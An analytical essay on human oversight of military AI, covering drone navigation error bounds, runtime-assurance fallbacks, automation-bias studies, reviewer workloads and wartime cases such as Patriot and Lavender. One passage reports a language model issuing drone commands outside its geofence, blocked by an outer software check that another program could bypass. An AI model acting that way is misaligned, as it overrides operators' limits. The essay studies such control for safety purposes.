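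Suppose a drone gets its position from map matching, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 m, and checks it against an inertial estimate with a typical error of 15 m. If both work properly, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(10² + 15²), or about 18 m. An alarm threshold of 3.29 standard deviations, or 59 m, produces one false alarm in 1,000 checks. A wrong match that shifts the position by 300 m will almost certainly set off the alarm, but one that shifts it by 40 m usually won't.

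With no alarm, the position can still be wrong by more than 59 m, because random errors in the two sources can hide part of a larger fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt aviation's method of bounding this error to a camera-based landing system. Their bound, called the protection level, has the form

protection level = g · λ + k · σ

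Here λ is the size of a fault that the test would miss with a chosen small probability, measured in units of the normal disagreement. The factor g converts λ into metres of position error, and k · σ is a margin for ordinary noise. For the drone, if the test may miss 1 fault in 1,000, λ is 3.29 + 3.09 = 6.38. With g = 18 m and k · σ = 3.29 × 10 m, the protection level is about 148 m.

The operator also sets an alert limit, the largest error the mission can tolerate. If the limit is 100 m, the drone must treat its position as unusable even if the two sources agree perfectly at that moment, because they are too imprecise to rule out a larger error.

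Extra measurements tighten the bound on position error, called the protection level. In simulations by Bruvik and colleagues, a neural network locates known points on a runway and a program works out the aircraft's position from them. At 2 km from the runway, with only its four corners as known points, the protection level along the approach was more than 700 m. It fell below 140 m when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. At 1 km, using 30 points instead of 4 cut it from over 400 m to under 26 m. A drone over forest or desert may have few distinct points to use.

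More measurements don't help if they are all wrong in a consistent way. Bruvik and colleagues explain that some faults look exactly like a real change in position, so the measurements still agree with each other. Unless engineers assume limits on which measurements can fail together, the protection level, which bounds the position error, is infinite. An enemy who imitates all the satellites at once can exploit this, because the fake signals are consistent.

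A comparison with inertial sensors can expose a sudden jump in the GNSS position, but an enemy could shift the position slowly instead. A false position that accelerates away from the true one at 0.001 m/s² produces the same growing disagreement as the sensor error in the earlier example. After ten minutes the drone is 180 m off, and comparing the two sources can't show which one is wrong, though a good map match could.

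### When one source is a learned model

For GNSS, engineers can base the probabilities in these calculations on historical records of satellite faults. Bruvik and colleagues found no comparable record for neural networks that locate points in an image, so they assumed that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On that assumption, the chance that exactly two of the four runway corners are wrong is about 6 in 100 million.

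But one cause can easily displace several points. The kind of glare Valuev and colleagues studied can spoil a large part of an image. Two wrong corners may then be nearly as common as one, and with only four corners the test can't handle two faults at once. The published bounds are based on simulated, bell-curve noise, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how safe a particular network is. The team plans to test the method on real runway images.

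The drone example shows how much the assumed probabilities matter. If 1 map match in 100 is badly wrong and the test misses 1 fault in 1,000, a serious undetected error happens once in 100,000 matches. Over a bombed city, perhaps 1 match in 5 would be badly wrong, which raises the risk twentyfold. The operator's screen would still show a protection level of 148 m. The network's estimate of its ordinary errors may also be too low. If their standard deviation is 30 m instead of 10 m, the protection level should be about 313 m.

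Conformal calibration avoids the bell-curve assumption, but it needs past flights that resemble the present one. Another defence is to combine sources that fail for different reasons. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear power plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Similarly, ten drones with the same map and matching network could all report the same wrong position. A learned map matcher is still useful for raising an alarm or proposing a correction, but a strike shouldn't depend on its position estimate alone until someone has measured how often it fails in similar terrain.

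### What to do after an alarm

A fallback has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. Jamming can block GNSS and the radio link at the same time, and a fast vehicle may have only seconds to react. The main options compare as follows.

| Response | If the radio link is lost | If only seconds remain | If the position is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler controller | Works on board | Works if the switch is automatic | Can hold height and speed, but not a geofence |
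| Hold | Works while fuel or battery lasts | Gains time if the vehicle can stop or circle | The vehicle may drift |
| Return | Works if programmed before launch | Gets the vehicle away from the target | Needs a rough position |
| Abandon the engagement | Works if automatic | Works until the weapon can't turn away | Works |
| Ask a person | Fails | Usually fails | Helps if the person has another source |

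Switching controllers is the basis of runtime assurance. A complex controller, such as a learned planner, runs the vehicle as long as it stays within set conditions. If it is about to leave them, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. This arrangement is called Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the vehicle safe or make it safe again, not complete the mission.

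*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a related method on a modified F-16 fighter jet, covering 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The software continuously predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it mixes more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until it has complete control. The pilot deliberately tried to fly through the geofence and below the minimum altitude, and the software prevented it each time. However, the measured g-force slightly exceeded its limit because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model of the aircraft.

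These flights are good evidence that software can enforce a boundary against a determined pilot. The tests used a human pilot, but the software can supervise an AI controller in the same way. However, the geofence is calculated assuming the aircraft's reported position is correct, so an undetected error of 180 m would move the enforced boundary by 180 m. The same problem affects the collision guidance that Yang and colleagues built into their diffusion planner, because it depends on the drone's position relative to each obstacle. A fallback for navigation errors must rely on something other than the suspect position, such as a barometer for height or a compass for direction.

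Simple checks can also stop a language model from sending a drone out of its area. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports 62 trials in which a model issued commands to fly outside a geofence. The software between the model and the drone blocked every one, and it also blocked such commands five times in real flights. The geofence did not limit altitude, however, and a command from another program could bypass the check. The team set its larger drones to land if they lost contact, which is reasonable on a test field, but in a war, landing could leave the drone in enemy hands or on a busy road.

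Returning is often a better default because it tolerates a fairly large error. In *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments*, Sciacchitano and Van Bossuyt (2026) simulate drones that search for a person in the sea without GNSS. The drones must stay within a set area and radio range, and the concept has them return to communicate. A drone whose position estimate is off by 180 m can probably still get back within radio range of a ship if that range is several kilometres. During an attack, the same error could lead a drone to destroy the wrong building.

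Abandoning the engagement requires neither a link to an operator nor a correct position, so it is the safest default for people near the target, though it can leave soldiers without a strike they need. Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon that can't stay within its limits to either stop the engagement or ask an operator, but without a link it can only stop. A missile close to impact may need a way to disarm itself or steer into open ground, and steering there again requires a correct position.

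Asking a person to verify a target helps only if that person has information the machine lacks. In Kunduz, the aircraft's satellite data link had failed, so headquarters had no video. The crew asked the controller on the ground to verify the target, and the controller replied "affirm", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*. The crew didn't know that the controller could not see the building.

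Even a working voice link was too slow to stop the attack. One minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building. The coordinates were those of the hospital, which was on the no-strike list, but nobody at headquarters made the connection. MSF called about 12 minutes into the attack. Campbell says headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

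A computer could have compared those coordinates with the list in well under a second. The US military's remedy included loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off so that they would rely less on later communications (CENTCOM, 2016). This protects a listed hospital even if the radio fails, but not an unlisted clinic, or any hospital if the aircraft's targeting coordinates are wrong.

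### Does navigation need its own human oversight?

One view is that people should limit where a vehicle may go, for how long and what it may do there, and leave the navigation to the machine. A person watching a dot on a map usually can't tell that the dot is in the wrong place. Constant supervision also needs a radio link, which jamming can cut and an enemy can use to help find the operator. Software applies its limits every fraction of a second, and on the F-16 it did so even against a skilled pilot. Thousands of Ukrainian drones attacked targets in Russia near Estonia in the period when 39 entered Estonian airspace, and it is hard to see how each drone could have had an operator in contact with it all the way.

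The opposing view is that navigation is part of the decision to use force, because a person who approves a strike relies on its coordinates being correct. A geofence can't contain a drone whose position reading is wrong. People can also notice evidence that no one programmed the machine to consider, such as a river on the wrong side of the aircraft. The sensor operator in Kunduz noticed that the grid and the chosen building didn't match. But the rest of the crew heard the warning and carried on, which weakens the argument for human oversight.

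Limits are the better tool for the flight itself, if they account for position error. A drone with a protection level of 148 m should turn back at least 148 m before its boundary. If it loses its last reliable fix, the protection level grows and the area where it may fly should shrink. It also needs a time limit that runs on its own clock, because a clock keeps working when the position is wrong. The time limit is only a crude backup, since a drone flying at 40 m/s covers 24 km in ten minutes.

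Human oversight is more useful when someone is about to turn a reported position into a target. The reviewer should see when the drone last had a reliable fix, which sources disagree, and a circle showing the protection level. If the circle includes a hospital as well as the intended building, the system should block the strike until another source distinguishes between them. A reviewer who sees only a sharp picture and a single pair of coordinates cannot tell that the error could be 148 m.

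## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

To catch a wrong recommendation, a reviewer needs information that didn't come through the machine, enough time to use it, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to refuse. If an old file still lists a clinic as a barracks, a reviewer who sees only the model's summary can't find the error. A reviewer with last week's aerial photographs might find it, given a few minutes to look at them and some experience of what a clinic looks like from above. Even then, the reviewer may approve the target if the commander wants 50 targets by noon and requires a written reason for every rejection but not for approvals.

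*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes a similar list that a NATO research team drew up. It has six items: freedom to choose among possible actions, the means to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. Each is a matter of degree. The list doesn't specify how much of each is enough, but experiments give some idea.

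### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on its shape. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

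People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. But these figures include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so a change isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to listen to advice.

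In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Across all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of rounds and the young civilians in 9.0%. For rounds where the AI was wrong, a statistical model estimated the rates at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

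Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets all attended an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but the model didn't adjust for year or country.

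People did much worse when they couldn't check the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

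When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online, even though it had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's humanlike appearance had little to do with the effect, because people still reversed their answer 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box. They were less likely to give in if their first answer was right, or if they had first identified the target as civilian.

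Holbrook and colleagues did not choose participants for military experience, and they deliberately made the task unlike real targeting. Their percentages also have a different base from the cadet study's because they cover only cases where the robot disagreed. Even so, the two experiments produced very different results. People mostly resisted the advice when they could compare it with an aircraft in front of them, and mostly gave in when they had only a fading memory to go on. An analyst approving a translation from a dialect they can't read is closer to the second situation.

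Expertise seems to help as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the studies that found bias used online crowdworkers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Three others that found bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and the bias was much weaker. So the high rates from online samples probably overstate how often a trained analyst with good evidence would be fooled, though they may be more accurate for an analyst who has a long queue and is eager to finish.

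Some people defer to AI because they believe it doesn't make mistakes. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a task in which participants had to pick a terrorist out of a group. Practically nobody chose person C unaided, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C, and all of them said they did so because they trusted AI. Chatbots may encourage the same habit. Researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender" and reported that it happens even when users know the model is wrong.

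The two aircraft studies, the drone simulation and the terrorist task all tested errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which the machine leaves something out and the person doesn't notice. This is a serious gap for staff who use language models, because most of the failures in *MA-Bench*, the test of military planning briefs, were omissions. These are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because the reviewer has to think of the missing point without a prompt from the text.

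### Rejecting good advice

People can also distrust a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had got all the practice aircraft right changed their answer about 24% of the time for a human analyst and about 20% of the time for an AI, when both were described as thoroughly tested and trained. So the people best able to do the task mildly preferred the human.

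The cadet study reports a much stronger result, but its figures probably don't mean what they seem to. It says that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%, making distrust far more common than overtrust in both groups. However, the AI was right in about half the rounds, so rejecting its correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting about nine-tenths of it.

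The more likely explanation is how the study counted responses. It counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer. With 702 civilians, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The study analysed 1,592, so it seems to have included rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Anyone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues do warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

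Distrust matters in targeting because it could lead a reviewer to reject a correct warning that a building is on the no-strike list. This study doesn't show how common such distrust is.

### A thousand recommendations a day

Suppose that software produces 1,000 target recommendations a day and five reviewers share them, each on an eight-hour shift. They have 5 × 480 = 2,400 minutes between them, or 2.4 minutes per recommendation, with no breaks. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 30% of those, then

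1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 70

wrong recommendations get through every day. Not all of these would kill civilians. Some would be empty buildings, and a later check might stop others.

The 30% is an assumption, and the table shows the effect of changing it and the other numbers. Another assumption in the table is that reviewers approve every correct recommendation. The higher catch rates in the rows with more time are guesses, since nobody knows how much an extra minute would help.

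| Recommendations | Reviewers | Minutes for each | Errors caught | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.4 | 30% | 70 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.8 | 30% | 70 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.8 | 45% | 55 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 5 | 4.8 | 30% | 35 | 7.2% |
| 500 | 5 | 4.8 | 45% | 28 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.4 | 60% | 40 | 4.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 12 | 80% | 4 | 2.2% |

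More time helps only if reviewers use it to find more errors. If an army doubles its reviewers but gives them the same summary to review for 4.8 minutes, it still approves 70 wrong targets.

Halving the number of recommendations is the quickest way to reduce the number of errors reviewers miss each day. It cuts that number from 70 to 35 even if reviewers catch the same share of errors, and it gives them more time for checking. To get the same result through detection alone, reviewers would have to catch 65% of errors instead of 30%.

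But a list half as long also contains half as many correct targets, 450 instead of 900, and the share of approvals that are wrong stays at 7.2%. If the army takes two days to strike the same number of targets, it makes the same 70 mistakes. Each approval becomes safer if reviewers catch a larger share of the mistakes or if the model is more accurate. Shortening the list makes approvals safer only if the software drops its weakest recommendations first or reviewers use the extra time to catch more mistakes. The last row looks so good because it combines a short list with 12 minutes per target, which might be enough to open the original video and look up the age of the file.

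Commanders may resist giving reviewers fewer targets to check. A former senior military official told Defense One that pressure to find targets grows in every conflict, because the prepared list starts to run out after about two weeks. An army is then most likely to give reviewers more targets to check when they are getting tired.

### The person who takes the blame

In the first row of the table, each reviewer approves about 14 wrong targets a day. Suppose one of those targets is the clinic. Investigators find the reviewer's name on the approval, see that the old file's date was two clicks away, and conclude that the reviewer should have checked it. This is true for that one target, but checking every file that carefully would have taken several times longer than the shift.

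Delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons call this kind of arrangement nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish explain the term as a human presence that exists mainly to satisfy a policy, with so little influence that the person couldn't fairly be held responsible for what the system does. Such a person can also serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the people who bought the system, set the pace and chose how many reviewers to employ.

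A reviewer who had 12 minutes and good photographs but approved the clinic as a target without looking has still done the job badly. The test is whether a competent person with the same queue and screen could have caught the mistake. An army can find out by giving several competent people the same case, mixed in with many others, under the same conditions.

The distinction also affects a popular reform. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. Designating the commander who decides how many targets the staff must process gives that commander a reason to slow down. But if the designated person is the analyst at the end of the queue, the rule creates a moral crumple zone, in which the analyst takes the blame for failures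 they had little power to prevent.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may lose skill if the software does most of the analysis. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that analysts who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments on their own. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told Defense One that people who use AI a lot will use their brains differently and need to remain able to criticise its output. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is doing anything to preserve its users' skills, or even monitoring the effects.

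These are informed worries, but neither the memo nor the article reports a measured loss of skill among military analysts. Analysts could also rely on the software when they have it without getting worse at working unaided. An army could test for lost skill by having analysts identify vehicles in images unaided, repeating the test with new images after they had used the software for six months, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had worked without it.

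More accurate software may make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the example, each reviewer handles 200 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong. If the model improved until only 1% were wrong, each reviewer would see two wrong ones a day. Suppose the catch rate then fell from 30% to 10%. Nine wrong targets a day would get through instead of 70, so the better model would still clearly be worth having. But the reviewers together would catch only one error a day, and the army would be wrong to count on them as a safeguard.

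### Changing what the reviewer sees

Several remedies are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. One requires reviewers to deliberate for some time before the machine shows its recommendation. Another shows the recommendation only if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both for life-or-death decisions and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals.

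There is some experimental support for having reviewers think before they hear the machine's answer, though it comes from a very different task. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study could deliberate for as long as they liked and answered before they heard from the robot, and they still usually deferred to it when it disagreed. Thinking first probably helps only if the reviewer has evidence to examine.

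Showing that evidence is therefore the more important change. For a target, the reviewer could see the original image beside the sharpened one, the date of each file, the intercepted message in its original language, and a circle showing how far off the coordinates might be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that supports this approach. In that review, the designs that reduced automation bias most got people to engage with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

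Information about reliability is harder to get right. In the cadet experiment, some advice came from a source described as extensively tested and some from one described as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets respond sensibly to evidence of testing. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the "tested" source more. A confidence score of 95% will influence careful reviewers most, and it will mislead them if it reflects the model's performance on images from another war.

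The evidence on training is suggestive at best. The cadets, who take courses on military technology and AI, made fewer errors than the civilians, but background in AI didn't predict errors once the analysis controlled for group. The earlier study gives a reason to be careful with short courses, because people with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. However, it compared different people, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make anyone worse. The obvious experiment is to assign analysts to training at random and count how many planted errors they catch.

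### Second reviewers and planted mistakes

A second reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's answer can't be swayed by it. This person looks at the raw material and writes down what it shows, and the system flags any disagreement. If the second reviewer independently caught 30% of the 70 errors the first one missed, 49 would remain. To reach 49 with a single review of each target, the catch rate would have to rise from 30% to 51%.

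As with a second monitor, the gain from a second reviewer depends on the two people making different mistakes. If both see the same blurred image, the number of missed errors stays close to 70. The second look also takes time. With only five reviewers, each look would last 1.2 minutes, and if that lowered the catch rate to 20% per look, 64 errors would get through. An army would do better to hire five more reviewers or to save the second look for targets near homes and hospitals. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments each decided alone, so those experiments don't measure how much a second reviewer adds.

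To test whether human review works, a supervisor can plant recommendations known to be wrong in the queue and record how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. With 20 planted errors a day, the army would have 100 after five days. If reviewers rejected 30 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to tell whether review is a real safeguard or a formality. The planted errors would take up about 2% of the reviewers' time.

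Planted targets have to resemble the model's real mistakes. A clinic listed as a barracks tests whether reviewers open the file, whereas an error as obvious as a tank in a supermarket car park would only test whether they are paying attention. The software also has to cancel every planted target automatically, because reviewers will approve some of them. As well as measuring performance, regular errors might keep reviewers alert if people become careless when a system is always right. That is an inference from the 2016 review, not a result from targeting staffs.

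### Rules about time, records and purchasing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt.

ARI bases its five-second minimum on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, citing a laboratory study of drivers and a Canadian defence report on identifying friend and foe. It says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture and keep improving until about seven. The proposed rule itself is untested. ARI also argues, from accidents with the Patriot air-defence system, that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it. If so, five seconds is too short. ARI responds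 that five seconds is a bare minimum that makes human judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A rule like this would at least stop the fastest rubber-stamping by weapon operators. It would do almost nothing for target lists, which it isn't designed to cover. At five seconds each, one reviewer could approve all 1,000 recommendations in 83 minutes. For lists, a cap on the number of targets per reviewer makes more sense than a minimum time, because a reviewer can wait out a timer without looking at anything.

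Rosen and Anderson-Samways want reviewers to examine each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. They don't specify how many reviewers or minutes this would take. With 12-minute checks, 1,000 targets would need 25 reviewers for one stage alone, so the proposal would require many more staff or a much shorter list.

They also want the system to keep logs, including a readable trace of the model's reasoning. A log can help catch an error before a strike only if somebody reads it in time. Afterwards, it can show whether the reviewer opened the original image, how much time the queue left for each target, and who set the quota. Those details make it harder to blame the operator for other people's decisions, while a log with only a name and a time of approval makes it easier.

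Both organisations want checks before purchase. ARI's version would require a supplier to demonstrate robustness and explainability, among other things, before winning a contract. The system would come with a document listing its training data, the gaps in that data, its known failures, and the uses it is unfit for. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it hadn't validated its model for compiling target lists. Under ARI's plan, the buyer would have had to read about that lack of validation before using the model to compile them.

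If certification kept out models that are wrong 10% of the time and let in ones that are wrong 5% of the time, it would cut the 70 errors to 35 and leave the reviewers with slightly more correct targets. That would help more than most of the changes to the review process. But the certificate would depend on the supplier's and the army's tests, and a model's accuracy can fall sharply in a new place.

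In January 2026, NATO's research organisation published a longer list of possible remedies. GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes 17 approaches, including technical design practices, measures of how well people understand a situation, and training for organisations. The research group stresses that there is no universal solution and hopes its list will lead to research on practical ones, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. It calls the methods "potential", and the same is true of most remedies in this field.

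One obstacle is that armed forces have no agreed way to measure human control. The summary of an earlier symposium by NATO STO, the same research organisation, includes a call for robust measures. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a reasonable first measure. It is inexpensive, it can be used equally to assess a rule about time, a new screen layout or a training course, and a commander can understand it without knowing how the model works.

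## What does the record of use in war show?

Evidence about oversight in an actual war comes mostly from official inquiries, leaks, journalists and wreckage, and seldom from errors planted as a test. These sources deserve different amounts of trust. A government may have confirmed a claim, unnamed sources may have told it to a reporter, or a writer may have inferred it from other facts.

Accounts of AI in war also tend to treat four causes of harm as one. Suppose an army bombs a clinic. A model may have mistaken the ambulances outside for military trucks (model error). A file may still have listed the building as a barracks (outdated data). The commander may have known about the patients and struck anyway to kill one fighter, because the orders on when to attack allowed it (permissive rules of engagement). Or the reviewer may have had no time to open the photograph that showed a red cross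 on the roof (hurried review). A better image classifier would help only in the first case.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Official inquiries examined both losses, so this case is much better documented than the later ones.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery tracked it. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the criteria for this classification were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft also did not answer the radio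 query used to tell friend from foe, probably because of a power failure.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

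On 2 April, a Patriot missile system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. US Central Command confirmed the misidentification. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) adds that a commander had ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

Patriot did well against the ballistic missiles it was built to stop. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the batteries engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed kills and one probable kill. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the software had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny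 error rate could lead to deaths. The task force thought largely automatic operation was poorly suited to those conditions and wanted operators to have more control.

No learned model was involved in any of this. A crude software rule caused the error over Kuwait, and a crew with one minute and little outside information failed to correct it. More human control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because an operator looking at the same screen could easily have fired too.

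### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The Israeli military confirmed on its website in November 2023 that it uses the system, and said that the system quickly produces targets for human analysts to check. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by the magazine +972 and based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

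According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name and having "zero added-value as a human". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also quotes this testimony. The main check was reportedly whether the target was a man. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

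The officers said the army approved this procedure about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found roughly 90% of them correct. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey for a figure of around 90%, which very probably comes from the same check. If the error rate stayed at 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 errors, though this number is an inference. Abraham's sources said the army lowered the score needed to mark someone when commanders wanted more targets, which would tend to add weaker matches. The list also does not show how many of the people on it Israel attacked.

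The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different words, since a database that ranks suspects could also be called a system that identifies them. They mainly disagree about what the analysts did, and records of how long each analyst spent on each name would do much to settle that.

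Permissive rules may have mattered more than the model. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after that day, but said its forces had followed the law.

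If the army carried out 100 strikes on suspected junior militants, with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike and 10% of the names wrong, the rules would permit up to 1,500 bystander deaths, and ten of the intended targets would be the wrong people. Halving Lavender's error rate would avoid five strikes on the wrong people and at most 75 bystander deaths in those strikes. Cutting the limit to five would lower the permitted number of bystander deaths by 1,000. Actual deaths would be lower because the limit is a maximum, not an average, but even if Lavender had made no errors, the rules would still have permitted most of the bystander deaths.

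Outdated data reportedly contributed as well. Abraham's sources described strikes on family homes some hours after another program had signalled that the target was there. Sometimes nobody checked again, and the bomb killed the family after the target had left. This could happen even if the name was right and the review was careful.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) think in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass a legal review of new weapons, and that the problem is more how the army used them. The leaked accounts support this, since they describe the army's choices about thresholds, checking and how many deaths to accept.

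The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports the Israeli army's argument that its AI systems make strikes more precise, but is sceptical of it. Better data processing could help an analyst tell one building from another. But showing that strikes are more precise requires comparing error rates with and without the software, and the only widely quoted figure is the leaked 10%.

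### Drones that finish the flight alone

Ukraine's self-guiding drones raise a narrower problem, because a person normally still picks the target. The pilot finds a vehicle in the drone's video and marks it on the screen. Software compares each new frame with the marked patch and steers the drone to keep that patch in the centre of the image. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues without the pilot.

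At 25 metres per second, the last 100 to 1,000 metres take 4 to 40 seconds. The pilot chooses the target but may be unable to change it or call off the attack during that time. Someone can walk up to the vehicle in 40 seconds. The software can also lose the target behind smoke or trees and lock onto something similar nearby.

The best reported gain in accuracy comes from autonomous guidance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, 2025) reports that it raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. Fewer armed drones should also crash in unintended places, though this is an inference.

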